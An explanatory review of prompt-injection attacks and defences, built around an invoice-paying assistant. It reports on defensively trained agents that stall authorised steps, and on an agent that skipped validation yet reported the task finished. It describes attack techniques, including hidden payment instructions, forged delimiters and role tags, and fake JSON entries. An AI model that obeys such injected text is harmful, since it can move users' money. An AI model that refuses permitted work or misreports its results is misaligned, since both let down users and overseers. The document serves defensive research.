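# Dividing responsibility for resisting prompt injection between model developers and deployers

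## Background: prompt injection, the parties and the layers of defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes a response. The attacker plants text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor smuggles database commands into a web form (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Companies now use models as "agents", which carry out tasks for a user with software tools, and connect them to inboxes, file stores and payment systems. A successful injection can therefore move money or leak correspondence.

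Two kinds of organisation do most of the defending against prompt injection. The model developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it, and can train it to disregard planted instructions. The deployer builds or runs an application on the model, and can word its prompts carefully, filter inputs and outputs, and limit what the application may do. They have no settled way to divide this work, or the losses when a defence fails.

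Suppose a small firm buys access to a model and hires a contractor to build an assistant on it. The assistant reads the invoices that arrive in the firm's mailbox, sends email and schedules payments from the firm's bank account. An attacker emails the firm an invoice with an instruction to pay the attacker's account, hidden from human readers, perhaps in white type on a white page. The attacker needs only the address where suppliers send their bills, not a login at the firm or access to the model. The assistant also has all three capabilities of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

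### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around the model, called the scaffolding, assembles this input, runs the model's tool calls and checks its output. To assemble the input, it joins several texts end to end, including the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the user's request, the earlier steps of the task, and whatever the tools have returned, such as the full text of the invoice. The model predicts the next token from all of this text, adds it to the end, and repeats. When the new tokens form a tool call, the scaffolding executes it. If the hidden line has led the model to predict a call that pays the attacker's account, the payment goes out even though no component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

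SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, and programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately so that the input never runs as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't be fixed this way because inside the model there is no distinction between "data" and "instructions", only a next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model, and he tells organisations to plan for residual risk, the chance and size of harm that remains after defences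 are in place.

Developers use role tags to mark each part of the stream as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each role a different authority. The model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how much the tags affect the model's internal representation of the text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where the style of the text affected the result far more than the tags did. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning registered as 85% "reasoning"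 under their proper tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as user text.

The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attackers succeeded about 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it measured the most. The gardening test used one small open model, and the wider experiments used now-old systems such as OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 family, so newer models may well keep roles apart better. Ye and colleagues also distinguish between a model that resists an injection because it identifies the text as coming from a tool and one that resists because the wording resembles attacks from its training. That distinction should still matter for newer models, because resistance that depends on wording can easily fail when an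 attacker finds new wording.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a tool's output would not solve the problem either. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) points out that such outputs often carry legitimate directions, as when a website asks for a code it has just sent to the user's inbox. Invoices are harder still, because the legitimate instructions to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date come from outside the firm, in the same document as the hidden instruction. The assistant has to act on the payment instructions and disregard the hidden one.

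### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types text into the application that overrides the deployer's instructions. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a similar case in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1.

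Indirect prompt injection works through third-party content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker needs no access to the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave early demonstrations, including one that started from text in the middle of an encyclopedia article and one that used an image. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that a recruiter's screening tool will approve it. The firm's doctored invoice is another example.

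Jailbreaking is a different problem, because there the user is the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a bad actor working against the intent of the user. A jailbreaker typically wants the model to say something severely unsafe, whereas an indirect injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*). For example, an injection might make the model pay an invoice to the wrong payee. A model's rules against dangerous content will not catch this, because paying an invoice is generally harmless.

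People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and had earlier objected to a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, that classifies jailbreaking as a form of direct injection. Ye and colleagues take a middle position and count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text impersonates a more privileged role. Willison worries that application builders who confuse the two will see injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor and conclude that it doesn't concern them.

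### The parties and what each can change

An application like the invoice assistant usually involves more than a developer and a deployer. A cloud host may run the model, and other companies supply the tools or connectors that link it to the mailbox and the bank. The table lists what each party controls.

| Party | What it can change | What it could do about the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights, classifiers on its own service, published warnings about known weaknesses | Train the model to disregard the hidden line |
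| Cloud host | The infrastructure that runs the model, optional classifiers for customers | Offer a filter that scans the invoice text |
| Deployer | System prompt, scaffolding, permissions, logs, approval steps | Allow payments only to known suppliers |
| Tool or connector supplier | What the tool returns and which actions it permits | Ship the bank connector with a read-only mode |
| End user | Which accounts to connect, which actions to approve | Check the payee before approving |

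One company can fill several of these roles. A developer that sells its own email assistant is also that assistant's deployer. CoSAI splits the deployer's role between the application developer, who writes the software, and the organisation that uses it. In the invoice case, those would be the contractor and the firm.

The defences differ in where they act. A trained defence changes the model's weights. A prompt-level defence changes only the text the model receives, for instance by marking off the invoice with delimiters or repeating the user's request after it. Classifiers read the text going in or coming out and flag what looks like an attack. Enforcement outside the model uses ordinary software limits, such as permissions and sandboxes (closed-off environments in which a program can do little damage), which hold even when the model follows an injected instruction. Frontier Model Forum's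 *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an overview from an industry body of AI developers, calls the model and its orchestrating software probabilistic, meaning that they fail in ways that are hard to predict. Tool access and the execution environment suit deterministic controls, which give the same answer every time. Tool access and the environment also determine how much damage a failure can do. An injection that achieves little against an agent with narrow permissions can cause a serious leak if the agent can access the whole file system and the stored passwords.

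Controlling a layer does not determine who is responsible for it. In *Prompt injection security*, part of the documentation for its model-hosting service Bedrock, AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure and leaves customers to prevent prompt injection. It compares this to a database service, where customers get a secure engine but must prevent SQL injection in their own code. If David C is right, the comparison makes the arrangement look more reasonable than it is, because database customers can use parameterised queries, which have no equivalent for Bedrock customers. AWS does supply a classifier, and it advises customers to grant as few privileges as possible, which deployers can do.

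CoSAI divides responsibility more widely, on the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, an injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems isolated from one another. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and responding to the incident.

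### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue about responsibility for an injection often mean different things by the word. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separate causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. For a dispute between companies over a lost payment, moral blame matters less than a question their list leaves out, namely who ends up out of pocket. That gives four senses:

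- The task of preventing harm. The contractor has the job of restricting the assistant's payments to known suppliers.
- Causal contribution to the harm. The model followed the hidden line and the permissions let the payment through, so the developer and the contractor both contributed.
- Legal liability for it. A Canadian ruling, which CoSAI cites, made an airline pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had misstated the bereavement policy.
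- Bearing the cost. The bank cannot recall the payment, and the firm absorbs the loss because nobody else is obliged to.

An actor can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. The firm can bear the whole cost even if it had no task it could have performed better, and a developer can contribute causally without owing anyone money. Porter and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for causation, under which an actor need only have been a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By that test, nearly everyone in the table could be a cause of a bad payment, so causation alone cannot determine how to divide the burden.

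Their criteria for assigning a task are more discriminating. The task should be clear, suited to its context, compatible with the actor's other duties, and achievable with the actor's means. For example, a small firm that cannot alter the model lacks the means to "prevent prompt injection", but it can "require a person's approval for any new payee".

### Measuring resistance

Most tests of these defences report some combination of three figures, which *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines for agents that use tools. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present, and *AgentDojo* does not count a task as completed if the system also carries out the attacker's goal. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal.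 Some testers instead count the share of scenarios in which any of several attempts succeeds, which gives a higher figure.

A low attack success rate means little by itself. If the firm's assistant stopped processing invoices altogether, its attack success rate would be 0%, because an agent that does nothing is never hijacked, but its utility would also be 0%. Smaller losses of utility are harder to spot, and the attack success rate does not record them either. Dhouib and colleagues asked an agent to make an authorised password change that required a verification code. The original model fetched the code with its tools and finished the job. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task unaided.

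A model can also appear secure because it is incompetent. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested models from 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. One likely reason is that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions.

Many of the published figures come from their test bed, AgentDojo, which simulates four environments: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment yields 629 security cases, 144 of them in banking. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Together they are almost exactly the invoice problem. The attacker's text is placed where an outsider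 could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a second language model as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has grown to over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, adds longer tasks in settings such as shopping and GitHub. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a system that treats everything it reads as untrusted will do badly on it.

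The attacker's effort affects test results at least as much as the choice of benchmark does. In a static attack, the tester fixes the text in advance, without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the tester repeatedly revises the text in response to the defence, by hand or with an automated search that keeps the attempts that come closest to working. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

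That result is better evidence of whether a determined attacker can break a defence than of how often the defence will fail in use. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and set aside cost. A fraudster who sends the same doctored invoice to a thousand firms is closer to the static case, at least until better attack texts become cheap to obtain. But even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. If each doctored invoice had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

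## Prompt-level defences: delimiters, sandwiching and spotlighting

Deployers often start with prompt-level defences because these defences need little code and no access to the model's weights. In the invoice case, the contractor would write them.

Without a defence, the assistant's model reads the system prompt, the firm's request to process the day's invoices, its own call to the mailbox tool, and then the invoice. Each method changes this sequence in one or two places.

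| Method | Change to the system prompt | What follows the mailbox call |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | The invoice |
| Warning | Tells the model to take no instructions from documents | The invoice |
| Delimiters | Explains the marks and forbids obeying text between them | An opening mark, the invoice, a closing mark |
| Sandwiching | None | The invoice, then the firm's request again |
| Datamarking | Explains the marker and forbids obeying marked text | The invoice with a marker in place of every space |
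| Encoding | Names the code and forbids obeying the decoded text | The invoice in code |

### Warnings and delimiters

A warning adds a few dozen tokens to each request. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can add one, including a firm that bought a finished assistant with a box for custom instructions. The method relies on the model to recognise which text came from a document and to give the system prompt priority over it. The assistant has to act on an invoice's payment terms, so the contractor cannot ban it outright from following documents. Instead, the contractor must specify that the assistant may take the amount and due date from the invoice but nothing else.

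In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested warnings on OpenAI models. A warning made almost no difference on GPT-3.5-Turbo. It helped more on the older text-davinci-003, but the attack success rate stayed high. Adding worked examples of ignored injections to the prompt brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo below 5%. Hines and colleagues advised caution about that figure because it is hard to keep such examples from resembling the test attacks.

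Delimiters are marks that the scaffolding puts before and after each tool result, and the system prompt explains what they mean. They add only a few tokens per result, but adding them requires access to the scaffolding, which the contractor has and the firm may not. The method also relies on the model keeping track of where the marked passage begins and ends, perhaps over several pages. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised documents, delimiters roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%.

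The marks can also affect performance on harmless tasks. Dhouib and colleagues ran Google's Gemma-4-12B on five benchmarks of ordinary tool use. With delimiters, its score fell from 55.9 to 50.4 on one office-task benchmark and rose from 65.4 to 69.2 on a conversational one.

### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, the scaffolding adds a message in the user's role after every tool result. The version that Dhouib and colleagues used begins "Please always remember that your task is" and repeats the original request. The model therefore reads the firm's request after the invoice, just before it acts. This method assumes that the model gives weight to recent text and to the user's role. As with delimiters, anyone who controls the scaffolding can use it.

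The added length grows with the task. Repeating a 200-token request after each of 30 tool results adds 6,000 tokens. The loss of ability can also be much worse than with delimiters. With no attack present, Gemma's score on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use over several turns, fell from 57.0 to 33.0. This may be because the reminder keeps restating the first request after the conversation has moved on. On another of the five benchmarks, Gemma's score did not change.

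These defences seem to reduce task completion less in single-document work. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 122 tasks using excerpts from real company filings, regulations, research abstracts and incident reports, with injections written in the vocabulary of each field. The model completed 91.8% of the tasks without a defence, 91.0% with sandwiching and 92.6% with delimiters. Each method lowered attack success from 25.4% to 18.9%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

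Sandwiching also relies on the injection setting up a rival task. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) instead planted false criteria for the user's own task. When a small Qwen model sorted spam, the false criteria flipped 92.7% of its correct verdicts without a defence and 94.2% with sandwiching. An invoice that misstated the firm's approval policy would work similarly, and repeating the instruction "process today's invoices" would not contradict it.

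### Datamarking and encoding

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft coined "spotlighting" for methods that make the origin of untrusted text more obvious to the model. They describe three forms and consider delimiters the weakest. The other two change the text itself.

Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so "Total due 30 June" becomes "Total^due^30^June". Every word is then next to a sign that the text is untrusted. This adds at most about one token per word. The method assumes that the model can still understand the marked text, and it works poorly on some text, such as program code. An account number printed in groups of four would also arrive with markers inside it, which the assistant would have to remove before paying.

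Encoding goes further and converts the whole document into a scheme such as base64, in which "Invoice 1042" becomes "SW52b2ljZSAxMDQy". Base64 increases the number of characters by a third and usually increases the number of tokens by more, because few whole words remain. Encoding requires a model that can decode the text while doing its task.

The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, undoes itself when applied twice. An attacker who knows that the deployer uses it can write the injection in ROT13, and the scaffolding will turn it back into plain English. This trick does not work with Base64.

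The original experiments used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a summary that mentioned the injected instruction counted as a failed attack.

- In summarisation, datamarking lowered attack success from about 50% to 3.1% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 40% to 0% on text-davinci-003.
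- In question answering, the rates with datamarking were 8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1% on GPT-4 and 0% on text-davinci-003.
- With encoding, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 0% in summarisation and 1.8% in question answering.

Datamarking did no measurable harm to GPT-3.5-Turbo on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding badly hurt the same model's performance, and Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the strongest models, such as GPT-4. The poor performance also weakens the encoding result, because a model that struggles to decode a document will also struggle to decode an injection inside it. Part of the 0% attack success rate may therefore be due to failed decoding.

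These numbers are now only of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and the attack was simple and static. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google, notes that designers generally tested spotlighting and similar defences on fixed sets of hand-written injections.

### Why a delimiter is not a parameterised query

Delimiters resemble parameterised queries, the database fix that David C said language models lack, but they leave everything in one stream. The model receives the delimiters, the invoice and the instruction not to obey the invoice together. No software enforces that instruction, so the defence depends on the model following it.

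Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, measured how loosely models treat such boundaries. Their main test used JSON, a format in which many tools return data as labelled fields. An email has a sender field, which the mail service fills in, and a body field, which the attacker writes. In the body, the attacker includes text that resembles a second email from somebody else. Ordinary software prevents confusion by adding a backslash before each quotation mark in the body, so that a parser reads the mark as plain text.

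Models often accepted the forged entry anyway. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the attack worked in 31% to 43% of cases. On GPT-5.2 it still worked 39% of the time when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks, a format any parser would reject. In the invoice case, the fake email could appear to come from a known supplier and give new bank details. It would contain no command, so a warning against obeying commands in documents would not address it.

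Hines and colleagues compare the problem to one in early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the signals to high frequencies so that speech would not trigger them by accident, but "phone phreaks" imitated the tones and made free calls. If the comparison holds, spotlighting should work better against accidents, such as a model acting on directions meant for a human reader, than against a deliberate attacker.

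### Forged delimiters and random ones

An attacker who knows the delimiters can copy the closing delimiter into the invoice and write an instruction after it, so that the instruction appears to be outside the untrusted text. Hines and colleagues assume the whole system prompt will eventually leak, so they advise against fixed delimiters.

The proposed defence is to pick new marks at random for each request. A mark of *k* characters from a set of *N* has *N*ᵏ possible values, so a single guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*ᵏ. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities.

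*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a scheme that draws delimiters from a pool of tested pairs. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, object that an attacker can keep using a pair from such a pool once it leaks. They compute a fresh pair for each request from the time, a session number and a random number, which adds negligible delay.

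One attack that combined disguised spelling with an appeal to urgency succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts on Llama-3.3-70B when the delimiters came from the pool, and in 38 when each request used a fresh pair. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, successes fell from 45 to 38, which could be chance. An attack that asked the model to repeat its delimiters obtained them every time, although an attacker can't use a fresh pair in the next request.

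The 38 successes came from attack texts that did not contain the right delimiter. Randomising the delimiter prevents an attacker from forging it exactly, but an inexact forgery may still work. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested both kinds of forgery on the role tags that developers build into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They hid an instruction to output a fixed string in short texts that five models had to classify or answer questions about. The bare instruction worked 62% of the time. When it followed a forged tag that the software converted into the real one, it worked 99.9% of the time. When they blocked that conversion, so that the model saw only text shaped like a tag, the instruction still worked 93% of the time.

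Blocking the conversion matters more once the prompt contains a warning. On Llama-3.1-8B, a warning cut the bare instruction's success rate to 4%, but the forged tag still worked 98% of the time. Blocking the conversion reduced that to 50%. All 256 open-weight tokenisers (the programs that turn text into tokens) that Yang and colleagues audited allowed this forgery, and the setting usually recommended to prevent it left 57% of them exposed. Deployers can install the fix themselves if they run an open-weight model, but with a closed model they have to rely on the developer's service.

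Choi and colleagues also added random suffixes to the names of data fields and told the model to trust only fields with the right suffix. In their JSON test, attack success fell from 31–43% to between 0% and 3%. In a fuller test with a GPT-5.2 agent, it fell only from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. The surviving attacks typically added a false entry to a list, such as a fake transaction in a history that the agent was adding up, and the agent counted the entry even though it lacked the suffix. Stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields stopped nearly all the JSON attacks, but it also removed legitimate web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on harmless JSON questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

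### Learned delimiters

*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses training to choose the delimiters. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can process. The method adds four new tokens, which mark the start and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data, and trains only their embeddings. For Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 numbers per embedding, this means training 16,384 values while the model's roughly 8 billion existing parameters stay frozen.

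Training used about 51,000 instruction examples, roughly half of them with an injection added. For each example, the unmodified model's answer to the clean input serves as the target, *y*⁺. Its answer to the injected input serves as the behaviour to avoid, *y*⁻. Training then minimises

L = −log p(*y*⁺) − λ log σ(β[log p(*y*⁺) − log p(*y*⁻)])

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer when the delimiters are present, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ and β are fixed weights. The first term rewards the clean answer. The second, which applies only to injected examples, rewards making the clean answer more likely than the hijacked one.

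On four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attack success on a set of everyday instructions fell from 55–94% to 0%. On a harder security benchmark, it fell from 35–51% to 2–13%. Usefulness stayed close to that of the undefended models and sometimes exceeded it. On Llama-3.1-8B, placing four trained tokens at the boundaries rather than at the very start of the input cut attack success from 23% to 0.5%. Forged delimiters gained attackers almost nothing, but Zhao and colleagues had trained on the same five forgery patterns they tested, so this is weak evidence that the defence resists new ones.

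LTBD falls between prompt-level and trained defences. Like a prompt, it changes none of the model's existing weights, but someone must use the model to train the delimiter embeddings and then input them directly, because they cannot be typed. A deployer with an open-weight model and suitable hardware can do that. The buyer of a closed model cannot, because they can send only text, though the developer could train such delimiters and offer them as an option. *StruQ* (2024) is clearly a trained defence, because it combines delimiters that users cannot type with fine-tuning of the model itself.

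### Dependence on the developer's training

Handwritten marks work only if the developer's training has already made the model tend to honour them. Yang and colleagues added the same short warning to the prompts of all five of their models. The success rate of the bare injected instruction fell from 58% to 0% on Gemma-4-31B but went from 98% to 99% on GPT-OSS-20B, for the same work and cost to the deployer.

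How well these defences work depends on the marks used and the kind of attack. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* found that long, repetitive marks made of ordinary keyboard characters worked best, while emoji never brought attack success below 10%, probably because the models treated them as decoration. In *TopicAttack* (2025), spotlighting made plain injections less successful on small open models but barely helped when the attacker faked turns of a conversation.

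A deployer therefore cannot tell from its prompt how much protection it has. The contractor would have to test the wording on the exact model the firm uses, and test it again whenever the developer replaces that model.

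## Trained defences: teaching the model which instructions to follow

Model developers usually build trained defences, although a deployer with an open-weight model can do some of the training. Every method needs examples of text containing an injected instruction, and a training signal that favours the correct response.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's full privileges. It proposed ranking instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user's message, the model's own earlier outputs, and tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher ones, as when a customer asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, but if two instructions conflict, it should follow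 the higher-ranked one.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and spread them across the levels. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. To produce indirect injections, the team used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train another model to plant instructions in search results.

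The training improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack it had not included. Putting the same ranking in the system prompt of a model without this training helped much less. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

OpenAI later added a level for the deployer, between its own system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule for the new ranking in terms of sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions at level *i* permit. Going from the highest level to the lowest:

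Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the contractor's prompt allows payments only to known suppliers. The model can't obey that prompt and also pay the attacker, so the hidden line in the invoice has no effect. But a hidden line asking the model to send a copy of the invoice to an outside address may not conflict with anything the contractor or the firm has written, in which case the model would follow it under this rule. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a tool result as conflicting, which has its own drawbacks.

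Adding levels to an instruction hierarchy creates more conflicts to train for. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the deployer's system prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data or tool output. The model therefore has to rank ten pairs of levels correctly.

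### Separating instructions from data

*StruQ* has only two levels, prompt and data. The application sends them separately, and a program called the front end joins them using reserved tokens as delimiters. The front end also deletes any copies of the delimiters from the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because an attacker could nest one delimiter inside another so that deleting the inner one leaves the outer one complete.

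The model still has to learn what the delimiters mean. StruQ argues that ordinary instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to do what it is asked, is a core cause of prompt injection because it rewards the model for following instructions anywhere in its input. StruQ therefore changes the training data. It leaves half the examples unchanged and alters those in the other half that have a data field. In some, it adds an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In others, it puts forged delimiters and a fake answer before the added instruction, so that the original task looks finished. The target answer always responds only to the real prompt.

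Hand-written attacks then succeeded no more than 2% of the time on two models with 7 billion parameters, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. An automated attack still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-7B, down from 97%. It uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to search for an effective string of characters.

### Training on pairs of answers

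*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to StruQ's loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss is −log p(*y*⁺), where *y*⁺ is the correct answer to an input that contains an injection. Minimising it makes the correct answer more likely, but the loss does not include the hijacked answer *y*⁻. A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can produce *V*ᴸ different answers of length *L*, so making one more likely has little effect on the probability of any other.

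SecAlign therefore trains on both answers. In one of its examples, the instruction is to write a Python function for a given task, and the data describes the task, which is to determine whether a number is prime. A question from an unrelated example, about whether dinosaurs exist, follows the description. The correct answer *y*⁺ is the function, and *y*⁻ is a statement that dinosaurs are extinct. A script can build such pairs by joining strings from an existing dataset, without any human labelling. Training then minimises

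L = −log σ(β[log(p(*y*⁺)/p₀(*y*⁺)) − log(p(*y*⁻)/p₀(*y*⁻))])

p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer when the injection is present, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before the training. The first ratio measures how much more likely the correct answer has become, and the second measures the same for the hijacked answer. The loss falls as the gap between them widens. The function σ, also used in LTBD's loss, reduces the effect of further widening once the gap is large, and β (0.1 in these experiments) sets how soon that happens. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

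On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack tested succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. The training changed less than 0.5% of the model's weights and needed four GPUs, so many deployers that use open-weight models could do it themselves. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) has since described attacks that are tailored to the models' architecture and break fine-tuned defences of this kind.

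SecAlign was tested on single answers, and it did badly on agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, because SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data. When an AgentDojo user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, that request was the last instruction, and the model returned an empty reply. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks before this training and 15.5% after it. Its attack success rate after training was 0%, mainly because it did very little of anything.

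Putting about half of the injections at the start of the data raised the completion rate to 84.5%, with an attack success rate of 1.9%. In the successful version, the model itself wrote both answers before training began, *y*⁺ from the clean input and *y*⁻ from the injected instruction alone. When GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the answers instead, the trained model completed only 57.7% of tasks and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues think that when the answers are in another model's style, training goes towards changing the model's style instead of improving its security.

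### Side effects on harmless work

Dhouib and colleagues measured how much defensive training changes a model's behaviour when there is no attack. They trained copies of Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 agent runs with injections, varying only the loss and its targets. One copy learned to reproduce fixed answers, as in StruQ, and another used DPO. They then compared each copy with the original model on 500 ordinary questions that involved no tools and no injections. At each token of the answer, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

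D(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v, where q(v) is the token's probability under the original model and p(v) is its probability under the trained copy. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows when the copy gives little probability to tokens that were likely under the original. The average was 0.044 for the copy trained on fixed answers and 0.029 for the DPO copy. With twice as many training examples, these figures rose to 0.061 and 0.037.

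DPO allows this drift because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log probabilities. If the log probability of the correct answer falls by 5 and that of the hijacked answer falls by 50, the loss improves even though the correct answer has become less likely. SecAlign also calculates both probabilities with an injection present, so the loss doesn't directly preserve the model's behaviour on clean text.

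Longer training can clearly make a model worse at its work, though Dhouib and colleagues do not claim that drift of this size does. They doubled the training steps for Meta-SecAlign's method on another open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, so a developer that measured only attack success would have chosen the longer-trained version. But the score on one Python programming benchmark fell from 64.6 to 13.4.

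The training also made agents stop before steps that the user had authorised, as when an agent abandoned the password change to ask the user for a code. Before this training, Gemma completed all seven harmless tasks that Dhouib and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. The copy trained on fixed answers completed none, and the copy trained with Meta-SecAlign's method completed three. In one task, the user asked the agent to open a course for enrolment, and the tool returned a message that the syllabus had to be published first. The Meta-SecAlign copy asked the user whether to publish it.

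Some failures were worse because the agent reported success. When a Nemotron agent had to finalise a payroll, a tool's output included an instruction to validate the timesheets first. The version trained on fixed answers skipped the validation and still reported that it had finished. Dhouib and colleagues chose these tasks to show the problem, so the results do not measure how common it is in practice.

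### Tool results that the agent has to act on

A tool result often contains information that the user could not have known when making the request. The bank connector might reject a payment because the reference is in the wrong format and specify the correct format. It might require the agent to verify a new payee first, or leave the payment pending until the agent confirms it. In each case, the payment will not go through unless the agent takes the required step.

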